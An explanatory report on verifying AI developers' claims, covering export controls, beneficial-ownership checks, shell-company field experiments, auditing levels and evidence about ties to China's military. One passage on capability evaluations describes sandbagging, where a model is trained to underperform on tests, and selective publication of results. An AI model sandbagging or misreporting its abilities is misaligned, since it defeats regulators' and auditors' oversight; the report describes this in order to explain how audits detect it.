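# How outsiders check who an AI developer works for and what it can do

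## The claims, the people who check them and the kinds of evidence

Suppose a two-year-old company asks to rent 4,000 AI chips for ninety days from a cloud provider, a firm that rents out computing power over a network. The company says it is independent, serves commercial customers and will train a model of modest ability. The provider must decide how much of this to believe, based on a signed form, a website and a deposit.

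Checking such statements from outside is called verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* uses the word for one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. The things it lists as worth attesting to include the size of a developer's computing resources, the results of tests on its models and the uses of those models. Governments care about verification because they now have rules that depend on facts the company knows and the checker mostly does not. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian and dual-use goods. California and the European Union put safety duties on developers of the most powerful models.

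### What the company claims

Each of the company's three statements can be false while the other two are true, so a checker has to take them separately.

A claim of independence is a claim about affiliation, meaning who owns the company and who can give it orders. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of ownership. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines the beneficial owner as the natural person (a human being, not a company) who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or for whom a transaction takes place. Better Regulation reproduces this definition from guidance to banks. A parent that is barred from buying advanced chips under its own name can get them through a subsidiary that passes for independent. The seller also gains a sale, which is one reason not to leave the checking to sellers.

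The statement about commercial customers concerns the end user, the person or body that finally uses a good or service, rather than whoever ordered it. A company with blameless owners can still pass its chips, or time on them, to a military laboratory. Diversion means passing exported goods to a user, or for a use, that the exporting state did not authorise. It benefits the hidden customer and the middleman, who takes a margin for letting his name be used.

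Capability differs from the other claims because a developer has reason to lie about it in both directions. It is tempted to overstate capability to investors and buyers, who pay for strong models, and to understate it to regulators, who impose duties on strong models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 computing operations, and more strictly to those that also have large revenues. A developer just above that threshold could avoid the law's duties by reporting a figure just below it. One easy check is to compare what the company told its investors with what it told the regulator.

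### What each checker can see and compel

Regulators have the strongest powers but often lack information. BIS can refuse a licence and penalise an exporter, but the sponsors of a bill to improve its information say, in a release from Rep. Kean's office, that it often lacks timely and credible evidence of violations. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil ones without evidence that the company knew, according to the legal-policy site Lawfare. This gives exporters some reason not to look too hard for violations. Regulators may also fail to use their powers. Insiders accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of impeding investigations into smuggled Nvidia chips, and investigators in the department turned to the FBI, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders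 say* of December 2026.

A chip seller sees the order, the buyer's papers and the delivery address, and it can decline to sell. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that nobody can recall a chip or control its end use after it has been exported. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, conceded to a Senate committee in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. Both could be true, because a seller can follow every rule without knowing where its chips end up.

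The cloud provider is better placed, since the chips stay in a building it controls and it can cut a customer off at any time. It bills by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim note that chip-hours convert into total operations. Take the company that wants 4,000 chips for ninety days. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the job achieves 40 per cent of that, the whole rental comes to

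4,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

about an eighth of the Californian threshold. The provider can thus be fairly sure that this rental alone will not carry a model over the line. It cannot see what the company rents elsewhere. Nor can it easily tell what the work is for, because training a model and running a finished one both use a great deal of compute (computing power), and some providers sell "confidential" services that make it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. On matters such as safety testing or past security breaches, cloud companies would probably have to rely on what customers report, as Allison and Triolo (2024) observed in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*.

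A rival lab cannot force a newcomer to disclose information, but it can buy access to the newcomer's model and test it, read its papers and hire its former staff. If the newcomer is also the lab's customer, the lab can search its own logs for signs of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The lab has technical skill that most regulators lack, but it also has an obvious interest in finding a competitor at fault.

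### Know-your-customer in banking

Banks have dealt with the first two claims for decades under a duty called know-your-customer (KYC), which requires them to establish who a customer is, who stands behind it and whether its conduct fits what it said. The FATF's standard, which its Caribbean counterpart, the CFATF, publishes as *Recommendation 10*, sets out the steps. The bank identifies the customer and verifies the identity from reliable, independent documents. It then finds the beneficial owner and works out the structure of ownership and control. Warning signs include nominee shareholders, who hold shares in their own names for somebody else, and a structure too complex for the business. The bank also learns the purpose of the account and monitors whether transactions match it. If it cannot complete these steps, it must refuse the customer or end the relationship, and consider reporting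 the matter. A bank that already suspects money laundering must report it, and may skip further questions that would alert the customer.

Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, and so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers began to split larger sums across days and accounts, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim proposed extending KYC to the rental of AI chips, where a customer could do the same by dividing one large training project into several small ones.

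### Five kinds of evidence

Checkers at all of these institutions use the same five kinds of evidence, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to fake: the developer's own statements, records held by third parties, physical inspection, technical measurement and testimony from insiders. The order varies with the claim being checked.

A developer can easily falsify its own statements. These include questionnaire answers, published test scores and, in the arms trade, the end-user certificate, a signed paper naming the final user of an export. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors take what the company tells them largely at face value. They can find glaring gaps in the paperwork and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not intentional concealment.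 Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, which Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 would not be feasible until late 2027 at the earliest.

Statements are still useful if they are worded definitely enough for other evidence to contradict them. On 1 December 2026, Huang said in a statement to House investigators that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed, a Singapore chip buyer under federal investigation, "did not divert chips to China". Two days later, he said in a Senate statement that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that a finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second version.

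Customs entries, bank transfers and electricity bills are good evidence because another party made them for its own purposes, so the developer would have to deceive or corrupt that party to falsify them. A company register is weaker evidence if the clerk merely copied what the company filed, because the checker is then relying on the developer's own statement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways of detecting forbidden AI projects and lists a way to evade each one that relies on records. For example, a developer could use shell companies to evade financial monitoring, or older or locally made chips to evade the analysis of customs data.

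Physical inspection makes lying harder still, because the developer must produce real chips in a real building. Officials already check arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery under the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which Wasil and colleagues take as a model. A dishonest developer with advance warning can borrow or move equipment for the day, so Brundage and colleagues want short-notice visits at their highest level, along with destructive testing of sample hardware to look for tampering. Finding the chips where the buyer promised is good evidence of their location but rather poor evidence of the end user, because an inspector cannot see who logs in from abroad.

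Technical measurement relies on physical traces that the developer cannot easily alter. The research firm TechInsights found that a Huawei AI chip appeared to have come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and TSMC reported the violation to US authorities only after hearing of this. Nobody else had uncovered it, according to Lawfare, and by then millions of chips had gone to China, so the evidence was strong but came very late. A data centre's power consumption gives an earlier signal, since it allows a rough estimate of the centre's computing. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse estimates may catch only large violations, and that a developer could hide the power use by putting the data centre inside a power plant.

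Measuring what a model can do is less reliable than measuring hardware. A capability evaluation, a structured test of a model's abilities, finds only what testers can draw out with prompts, tools or further training, a process called elicitation. A developer can lower the score by training the model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or make the model look more capable by publishing only the favorable tests. Brundage and colleagues place the means of detecting both at their second level, where auditors work for months, rerun some of the company's own tests and have some access to the inside of the model. Checkers cannot measure affiliation, such as who a developer's beneficial owner is, so they rely on documents and people.

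### Testimony from insiders

Insiders know what the company meant to do, which meters don't record. Their testimony is stronger evidence when they risk something by giving it. An employee who supports the employer's statement adds little to it, but one who contradicts it usually has something to lose, and a developer can hardly fabricate such a witness in its own favour. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His willingness to lose the money is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still have been wrong, and insiders can misunderstand what they see or carry a grudge.

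Insider testimony is hard to fake but comparatively easy to suppress. One way to suppress it is by contract, as the episode shows. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that AI companies can neutralise protective statutes through the agreements they require employees to sign. Another way is to limit how many people know, and Wasil and colleagues expect determined violators to keep projects small and secret and perhaps to block staff from contacting the authorities. They suggest regular interviews, so that a worker who talks to an inspector does not stand out. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a precedent, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors an explicit right to interview a facility's staff.

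Interviews can also expose a false account without a whistleblower if the questioner compares several people's answers. US lawmakers questioned both Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the company's lawyer, who contradicted him on key issues, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia lawyer contradicts CEO, says former Megaspeed executive sought job*. If a developer refuses all access, states can still spy on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work.

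Financial rewards encourage witnesses to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of the sanctions that their information produces. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people exposed the misuse of up to $58 billion a day of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. The firm settled for $415 million, and the three received $83 million. IAPS's *Issue Brief* on the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill to set up a similar scheme at BIS, credits the securities programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Rewards tempt people to exaggerate, but those who invent claims gain little from a scheme that pays only when a penalty follows.

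The law on capability claims is newer and has more gaps. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and it protects employees from retaliation if they reasonably believe their company has done so and report it to the authorities. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this as a real gain but doubts that the penalty will deter retaliation, because the state can fine a company with revenues above $500 million at most $10,000 for it, though the employee can also sue. In the European Union, people who report violations of the AI Act are protected against retaliation from 2 August 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. The Californian law leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, find that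 a pending federal bill could also leave contracted evaluators unprotected. These are often the people a company hires to test its models, and so the most likely to notice that it has understated what a model can do.

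## Finding out who owns and controls a developer

The company that wants 4,000 chips for ninety days says it is independent. To check this, the provider must first identify the legal entity making the request. It then traces the chain of shareholders upwards. Finally, it looks for anyone who can give the company orders despite holding few or no shares. If the provider gets the legal entity wrong, it may carefully investigate the owners of the wrong company.

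### The legal entity

Customers tend to introduce themselves by brand, but contracts and registers use company names. For example, Manus is an AI agent whose maker the US company Meta bought in December 2025. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the business was first centred on Butterfly Effect Technology in China. By mid-2025 the founders had replaced this structure with a holding company in the Cayman Islands and an operating company in Singapore, Butterfly Effect Pte. A supplier with only the name "Manus" on file could not have told which of these companies it was selling to.

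The checker asks the customer for its registered name, registration number and country of incorporation, then independently looks the company up in the official register. The same entity should appear on the contract, the invoice and the bank account that pays. If another company pays, it needs the same checks as the customer. The date of incorporation can also help, because a firm formed a few weeks after a similar firm lost its access to chips may be the same business under a new name.

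### The chain of shareholders

Next, the checker lists every shareholder and the size of each holding. If a shareholder is a company, the checker lists that company's shareholders too, and continues until it reaches a person, a government or a publicly traded company that nobody controls. The checker has to record voting rights separately from financial stakes, because founders often keep shares that carry ten votes each and can outvote the investors who put in most of the capital.

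Tracing a developer's owners is routine clerical work until it leads to a shell company (one with no real business of its own) whose owner nobody has recorded. International standards require shell companies to be traceable to their real owners, and the agents who form them are supposed to check who the customer is. In an experiment called Global Shell Games, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether agents do this.

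In *Global Shell Games* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2014), Sharman describes how the team posed as 21 fictitious people and emailed company-formation agents around the world to ask what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. The invented customers were all consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential, which are ordinary reasons for forming a company and also a common cover story. According to *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), the team found 3,773 agents, almost half of them in the United States, through Google searches and made 7,146 approaches in 2010 and 2011. The team varied the customer's nationality and the wording at random, so that some emails looked much riskier than others. A reply counted as compliant if the agent demanded an authenticated copy of a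 photo identity document, partly compliant if a plain copy would do, and non-compliant if the agent asked for no identification.

About six in ten emails got no answer. Agents refused the business 747 times, asked for identification 1,418 times and offered a company without requiring any identification 616 times. Those 616 offers were 9 per cent of all approaches, 22 per cent of replies and 30 per cent of replies from agents who were willing to sell. At the 9 per cent rate, somebody who wanted an anonymous company would need eleven or twelve attempts on average.

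Rich countries did worse than tax havens. A customer had to approach more than 25 agents in offshore centres to get an anonymous company, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Most US agents ignored the emails, probably because many serve only domestic clients, but of the 336 willing to sell, 274 asked for no identification. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, found the same pattern among 1,639 firms in 176 countries.

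Agents also paid little attention to risk. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, report that an offer to pay a premium made agents less likely to comply, while a reminder of international law had no significant effect. (Allred and colleagues did find that firms in tax havens responded to such reminders.)

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Non-compliance rose slightly, from 8.7 to 10 per cent of approaches, and full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. The two pools of agents differed, so Findley and colleagues draw only tentative conclusions, but these results give little evidence that a decade of new rules made anonymous companies harder to buy. The researchers also compared each jurisdiction's laws in 2010 with its agents' conduct. Agents tended to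 behave better where laws were stricter, but the laws accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation. The United States stood out because its agents behaved much worse than its laws would suggest.

The experiment could have understated or overstated how well agents identify a company's real owner. It recorded what agents asked for by email, and some might have demanded a passport later, before completing the sale. But a passport identifies only the person who came forward as the owner, and that person may be a nominee.

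### Ownership registers

In the decade between the two rounds, the main new policy was the beneficial-ownership register, an official list of the people who own or control each company. Britain and the European Union promoted public registers, but the early ones listed what owners reported without verification. For example, Findley and colleagues found that the British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

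Britain began requiring directors and beneficial owners to verify their identity in November 2025. This should keep invented people off the company register, but not nominees. The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to registers of beneficial owners in November 2022 on privacy grounds, so outsiders may have to show a legitimate interest before they can search them.

From January 2024, the US Corporate Transparency Act required many US and foreign companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. In March 2025, an interim rule exempted companies formed in the United States. The exemption became permanent in August 2026, and FinCEN will also delete what US persons had already reported, according to U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Weber and Issar's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule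 Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers* (2026) explains that the duty now applies only to foreign entities and their foreign owners. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* adds that the entities must be companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction.

A foreign parent can therefore avoid the duty by setting up its buying company in Delaware, one of the states whose agents did especially badly in Global Shell Games. Investigators lost more than chip sellers, who could not have searched the database themselves because it was never public.

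### How much ownership counts

Once the checker has a chart of shareholders, it must decide how large a stake is enough to treat the customer as belonging to someone else. Checkers commonly use three tests, which can produce different results for the same chart.

Beneficial-ownership rules usually cover any individual who owns at least 25 per cent of a company or controls it in some other way. Five partners who own 20 per cent each all fall below that threshold. No individual holds a quarter of the shares in a subsidiary of a state-owned group, or in a publicly traded company with many small investors, so the share test doesn't identify anyone there either. Under the FATF's standard for banks, the bank then looks for someone who controls the company by other means and, if it finds no one, identifies a senior manager instead, so its file can look complete even if the person named owns none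 of the company.

US sanctions use a higher threshold and count ownership differently. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blocks dealings with any company in which sanctioned persons together own half or more, directly or indirectly. A holding through an intermediate company counts only if sanctioned persons own at least half of that intermediate company, and then its entire holding counts.

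Suppose a sanctioned firm, A, owns 60 per cent of B, and B owns 50 per cent of C. The rule covers B because A owns more than half of it. B's 50 per cent of C then counts in full, so the rule also covers C, although A's economic share of C is only 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent. If A reduces its holding in B to 49 per cent, the rule no longer covers B, so B's holding in C no longer counts and the rule doesn't cover C either. Yet A's economic share of C has fallen only from 30 to 24.5 per cent, and if small investors hold the other 51 per cent of B, A probably still controls B.

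The table compares the two thresholds on four chains, assuming that one person owns all of A and that the checker multiplies the holdings along each chain to apply the 25 per cent test.

| Chain of holdings | Owner's economic share of the last company | 25 per cent test | 50 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A owns 60% of B; B owns 50% of C | 30% | catches C | catches C |
| A owns 49% of B; B owns 50% of C | 24.5% | misses C | misses C |
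| A owns 49% of B; B owns all of C | 49% | catches C | misses C |
| A owns 50% of B; B owns 50% of C; C owns 50% of D | 12.5% | misses D | catches D |

The 50 per cent rule can thus cover a company in which the sanctioned firm has an eighth of the economic interest and miss one in which it has almost half. Somebody who owns half of a company can usually at least block its decisions, so the rule tracks control through a chain of companies rather than shares of profit. A seller can also apply it without judging anybody's motives, which may be why others have borrowed it. Anthropic adopted a majority-ownership rule for its own customers in September 2025.

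The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips according to where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Since November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to supply these chips to a company with its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An exporter also needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries, wherever the buyer itself is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this on 31 May 2026, after questions about whether the requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get high-end chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*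 (2026) extended the headquarters test to large-scale rental of chips in foreign data centres.

The test covers a wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company without any need to calculate ownership percentages. It is weaker against large minority holdings, and the May guidance doesn't define a headquarters or specify how large a holding makes one company another's parent. A company can also move its headquarters. According to UTS, Manus moved to Singapore in June 2025 with 40 of its 120 employees and dismissed the rest. Its early backers reportedly included the Chinese technology group Tencent, and Meta said no Chinese ownership would continue after its purchase of Manus (Fortune, 2025).

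China's planning agency ordered Meta and Manus to unwind the sale anyway (Gordon, 2026, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*). By August 2026 Manus was separating from Meta, and Tencent was in talks to become its largest shareholder, according to Entrepreneur's *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again*. Manus's address was in Singapore throughout. If Tencent took 30 per cent, for example, and no other shareholder held nearly as much, a chip seller would have to decide for itself whether Manus now had a Chinese parent.

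### The Affiliates Rule

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. For most of its history, the list did not cover a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS named it too. If a listed company formed a new company abroad, the list did not cover the new company until BIS found it and added it. Even a sales office that a listed Chinese firm ran in Malaysia was generally outside the restrictions, according to BIS answers quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*.

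In September 2025 BIS replaced this approach with the Treasury's 50 per cent rule. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together owned half or more. In one of its examples, two listed companies own 35 and 15 per cent of a third company. Because their stakes add up to 50 per cent, an exporter needs a licence to supply the third company, on the terms that apply to the more heavily restricted owner. The restriction also covers any company in which the third company holds half or more.

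The rule also moved work from the government to exporters. An exporter could no longer rely on searching the government's list, because it no longer included every restricted company. The exporter had to find out who owned its customers, and could be liable even for an honest mistake. If it knew that a listed company held shares in a customer but could not establish how many, it had to resolve that uncertainty, obtain a licence or find an exception before shipping anything. Secrecy about the size of the stake would therefore have delayed the sale, although secrecy normally helps the buyer. But this provision worked only if the exporter knew that there was a listed owner, and an anonymous shell company in the ownership chain could keep it from finding out.

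If a listed company held a large minority stake in a customer or shared directors with it, BIS treated that as a warning sign that called for further inquiry. Neither was enough by itself to restrict the customer. BIS also asked the public whether the 50 per cent threshold was too high.

The rule was in force for six weeks. President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea that autumn, and the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earths, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put this into effect in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing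 room* (2026) describes the extension as part of the trade truce. Because the United States suspended the rule in return for a trade concession, the suspension is poor evidence about whether the rule would have worked.

In December 2026, a separate subsidiary of a listed company can buy US goods unless BIS has named the subsidiary itself or another control applies. The headquarters test is one such control for advanced chips, and it still covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The suspension matters more for less advanced goods, and for joint ventures in which a listed company owns exactly half and it is debatable which owner is the parent.

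### Control without shares

A company will usually obey anyone it cannot do without, whether or not that person owns shares. The quickest way to find such a person is to ask where the money comes from. The rental in the example is 8.64 million chip-hours, which costs about $17 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A two-year-old company with few sales has not earned that much, so someone else has supplied it. The provider can ask for bank records and accounts that show who.

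If a lender funds the developer, the terms of the loan matter more than its size. An ordinary bank loan gives the bank little say in the business. A lender that can convert its loan into shares can become the owner when it chooses, and one that can demand repayment at any time has almost as much power. Some lenders also take the right to appoint a director or veto large contracts. If the developer's chips are security for the loan, the lender could take them after a default, including one the developer makes on purpose.

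Customer deposits are easier to overlook. A customer that pays for two years of computing in advance may have financed the chips, but the accounts record its money as a debt to a customer, and it won't appear in a list of shareholders. The checker should compare the deposits with the cost of the hardware and find out whether the customer also chose it. Getting nearly all revenue from one customer can be a similar warning sign, though this is common among young firms and often innocent. CoreWeave, an American cloud provider, was not a front for Microsoft, although Microsoft provided 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue.

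The checker can also compare the names of directors, company secretaries and bank signatories with those at the suspected parent company, and find out where the senior engineers worked before and who pays them now. A director who sits on the boards of hundreds of unrelated companies is probably a professional nominee, who acts on someone else's instructions. Shared engineers are better evidence than a shared address, because one corporate-services office may house thousands of unconnected companies. For this reason, the BIS Affiliates Rule did not cover the subsidiaries of a company whose only link to the Entity List was its address.

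US sanctions cases show that evidence of what a firm's managers knew can outweigh legal opinions and written assurances. The law firm Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes a $216 million penalty that OFAC imposed in June 2025 on GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm that managed money for Suleiman Kerimov, a sanctioned Russian oligarch. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing company was not blocked, because no sanctioned person owned half of it. OFAC rejected the opinion because GVA's senior managers had dealt with Kerimov and his nephew in person and knew whose money it was. IPI Partners, a Chicago firm, had written assurances that its investor was not acting for anyone under sanctions. It still paid $11.5 million to settle, because its executives knew that Kerimov was the source of the funds.

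Jenner & Block report that OFAC's guidance of March 2026 lists signs of a sham transfer, including an unreasonable price, a sale to a relative or close associate, a transfer close to the date of the sanctions, and evasive answers about the former owner's role. In the chain of A, B and C, if A sold 11 per cent of B to its founder's cousin in the week after A came under sanctions, a checker should doubt that A's holding had really fallen to 49 per cent.

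A chip seller usually knows less about its customer than GVA or IPI did. Both firms already knew the man behind the investment, while a seller with a new customer may have only documents. The seller can ask questions that are hard to answer vaguely, such as who can appoint or dismiss a director, who can veto a contract, and who supplied the deposit and on what terms. The sales contract can also require the customer to report any change of ownership, large loan or new director, and let the seller stop service if the customer doesn't.

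## Tracing ties to governments and armed forces

A developer owned entirely by private shareholders can still earn most of its money from an army. It may also do research that a government funds in the hope of using it later, and in some countries the security services can order it to help them. An ownership chart shows none of these ties. If the company that wants 4,000 chips says it has only commercial customers, the provider has to find out what it sells, who funds its research and who its engineers work with.

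Much of the evidence of these ties is public, because governments publish their purchases and researchers publish their work. Outsiders can search these records for the company's registered name in its original language, then for its parent company, subsidiaries and founders.

### What each record proves

Procurement notices are usually the best place to start. They are either requests for proposals, which describe what an army wants, or award notices, which name the winner and often the price. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* found the Chinese military's requests strikingly explicit, probably because the military hoped to attract commercial firms from outside the defence industry. A request that names a developer's model shows that the buyer wants the model, but not that the developer will supply it, since a reseller might.

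| Record | What it proves | What it only suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Request naming a company's product | The army wants the product | The company will supply it |
| Award notice | The army chose the company for a stated job | The company delivered, and the army uses the result |
| Grant or state investment | The state paid | The state directs the work |
| Patent | The owners claimed an invention | Somebody has built it |
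| Joint paper | The authors worked together on that subject | Their employers have an agreement |
| Shared laboratory | Two institutions agreed to cooperate | The work is military |
| Staff career | A person once worked for the state | That person still acts for it |
| Government blacklist | A government made a finding under its own rules | The company serves an army today |

Patents and papers are the easiest sources to read too much into. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences holds patents on drone clustering and air-combat algorithms. These are good evidence of what its researchers think about, but they don't show that anyone has flown the drones, because a patent office doesn't check that.

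### Who wins the Chinese military's AI contracts

The largest public study of such records is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found candidate notices with a list of Chinese keywords, then classified each one twice, once with a longer keyword list and once with an OpenAI language model. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed. They defined AI broadly, including drones, data processing and virtual-reality training.

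1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent wherever the subsidiary named one, then looked more closely at the 338 organisations that won two or more. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that report no state ownership.

Nontraditional vendors, which are firms with no evident state ownership, made up 243 of the 338 and won 764 contracts. Research institutions won 423, and state-owned enterprises won about 410, judging by their totals and averages. The nontraditional vendors won about 48 per cent of the group's contracts but only about 26 per cent of the disclosed value ($100.8 million of $387.1 million), because the average contract of a state-owned enterprise was more than four times as large as theirs.

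The PLA buys a great deal from companies that look private. It is unclear how many really are, because the researchers relied on each firm's own account of who owned it, and they expect many to have indirect or hidden ties to the state. For example, iFlytek Digital, which won the most contracts (20), used to belong to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that BIS put on its Entity List in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership.

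The count is also a minimum, because the data exclude classified contracts. McFaul and colleagues note that doing well on a public contract can give a firm access to others that the PLA awards by invitation. Finding no awards under a company's name is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't work for the PLA.

Several weak records can help to explain a strong one. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, in 2016. That proves little by itself, since engineers change jobs everywhere. Two regional governments then invested in the company, which is more suggestive but still common in China. What settles the question is that Tengden sold a complete combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. (The name would be "Tengdun" in a more literal rendering, which is one reason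 to search in Chinese.)

Existing lists of risky institutions are only a partial guide. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by their military links. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts in the CSET data, it rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and did not cover the other eight. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for navigation software for unmanned platforms.

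Official lists are often late. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 of the contracts in 2023 and 2024. The Pentagon added it and Fudan University to a research blacklist in July 2026, according to *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026). Most of the private vendors and research institutions in the study faced no US sanctions.

### The allegations against DeepSeek

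DeepSeek, a developer based in Hangzhou, publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download them and run the models on their own machines without asking or telling DeepSeek. This makes it hard to judge US allegations that DeepSeek helps China's military, because the military could be using the models without the company's help.

The first allegations against DeepSeek concerned the Chinese state in general. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) accused the company of passing American users' data to the Chinese Communist Party and of training on material it had unlawfully obtained from US models. According to Claims Journal (2025), the committee cited corporate filings and called the company's ties to Chinese government interests "significant". It described links to hardware distributors with state connections and to Zhejiang Lab, a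 Chinese research institute. If the filings are right, these ties are real, but Chinese companies often buy servers from distributors with some state connection, and none of this is evidence that DeepSeek worked for the army.

In June, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided and will likely continue to provide" support to military and intelligence operations (Air Freight News, *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*). The official said this help went "above and beyond" open access to the models (Capital Brief, *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China's military, evading export controls*). The main evidence offered was that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in PLA procurement records, according to TVB News' *US official* (2025).

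The official withheld almost everything an outsider would need to check this. According to Arise News' *DeepSeek Supported China's Military and Bypassed Export Controls, Says US Official*, the official spoke anonymously. Reuters could not verify the procurement data. The official also alleged that DeepSeek had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia, but declined to say whether it had succeeded or to describe the companies. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired chips.

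The figure of 150 is less informative than it sounds because it may cover different kinds of reference. One might be a request for any server that can run DeepSeek's model, another an award to a systems integrator that had installed the free version, and a third a contract with DeepSeek itself. Only the third kind would support the word "willingly", and the official did not say how many of the 150 were of that kind.

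In January 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee, John Moolenaar, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). He acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use when Nvidia gave the help. Nvidia answered that it made no sense for China's military to depend on American technology.

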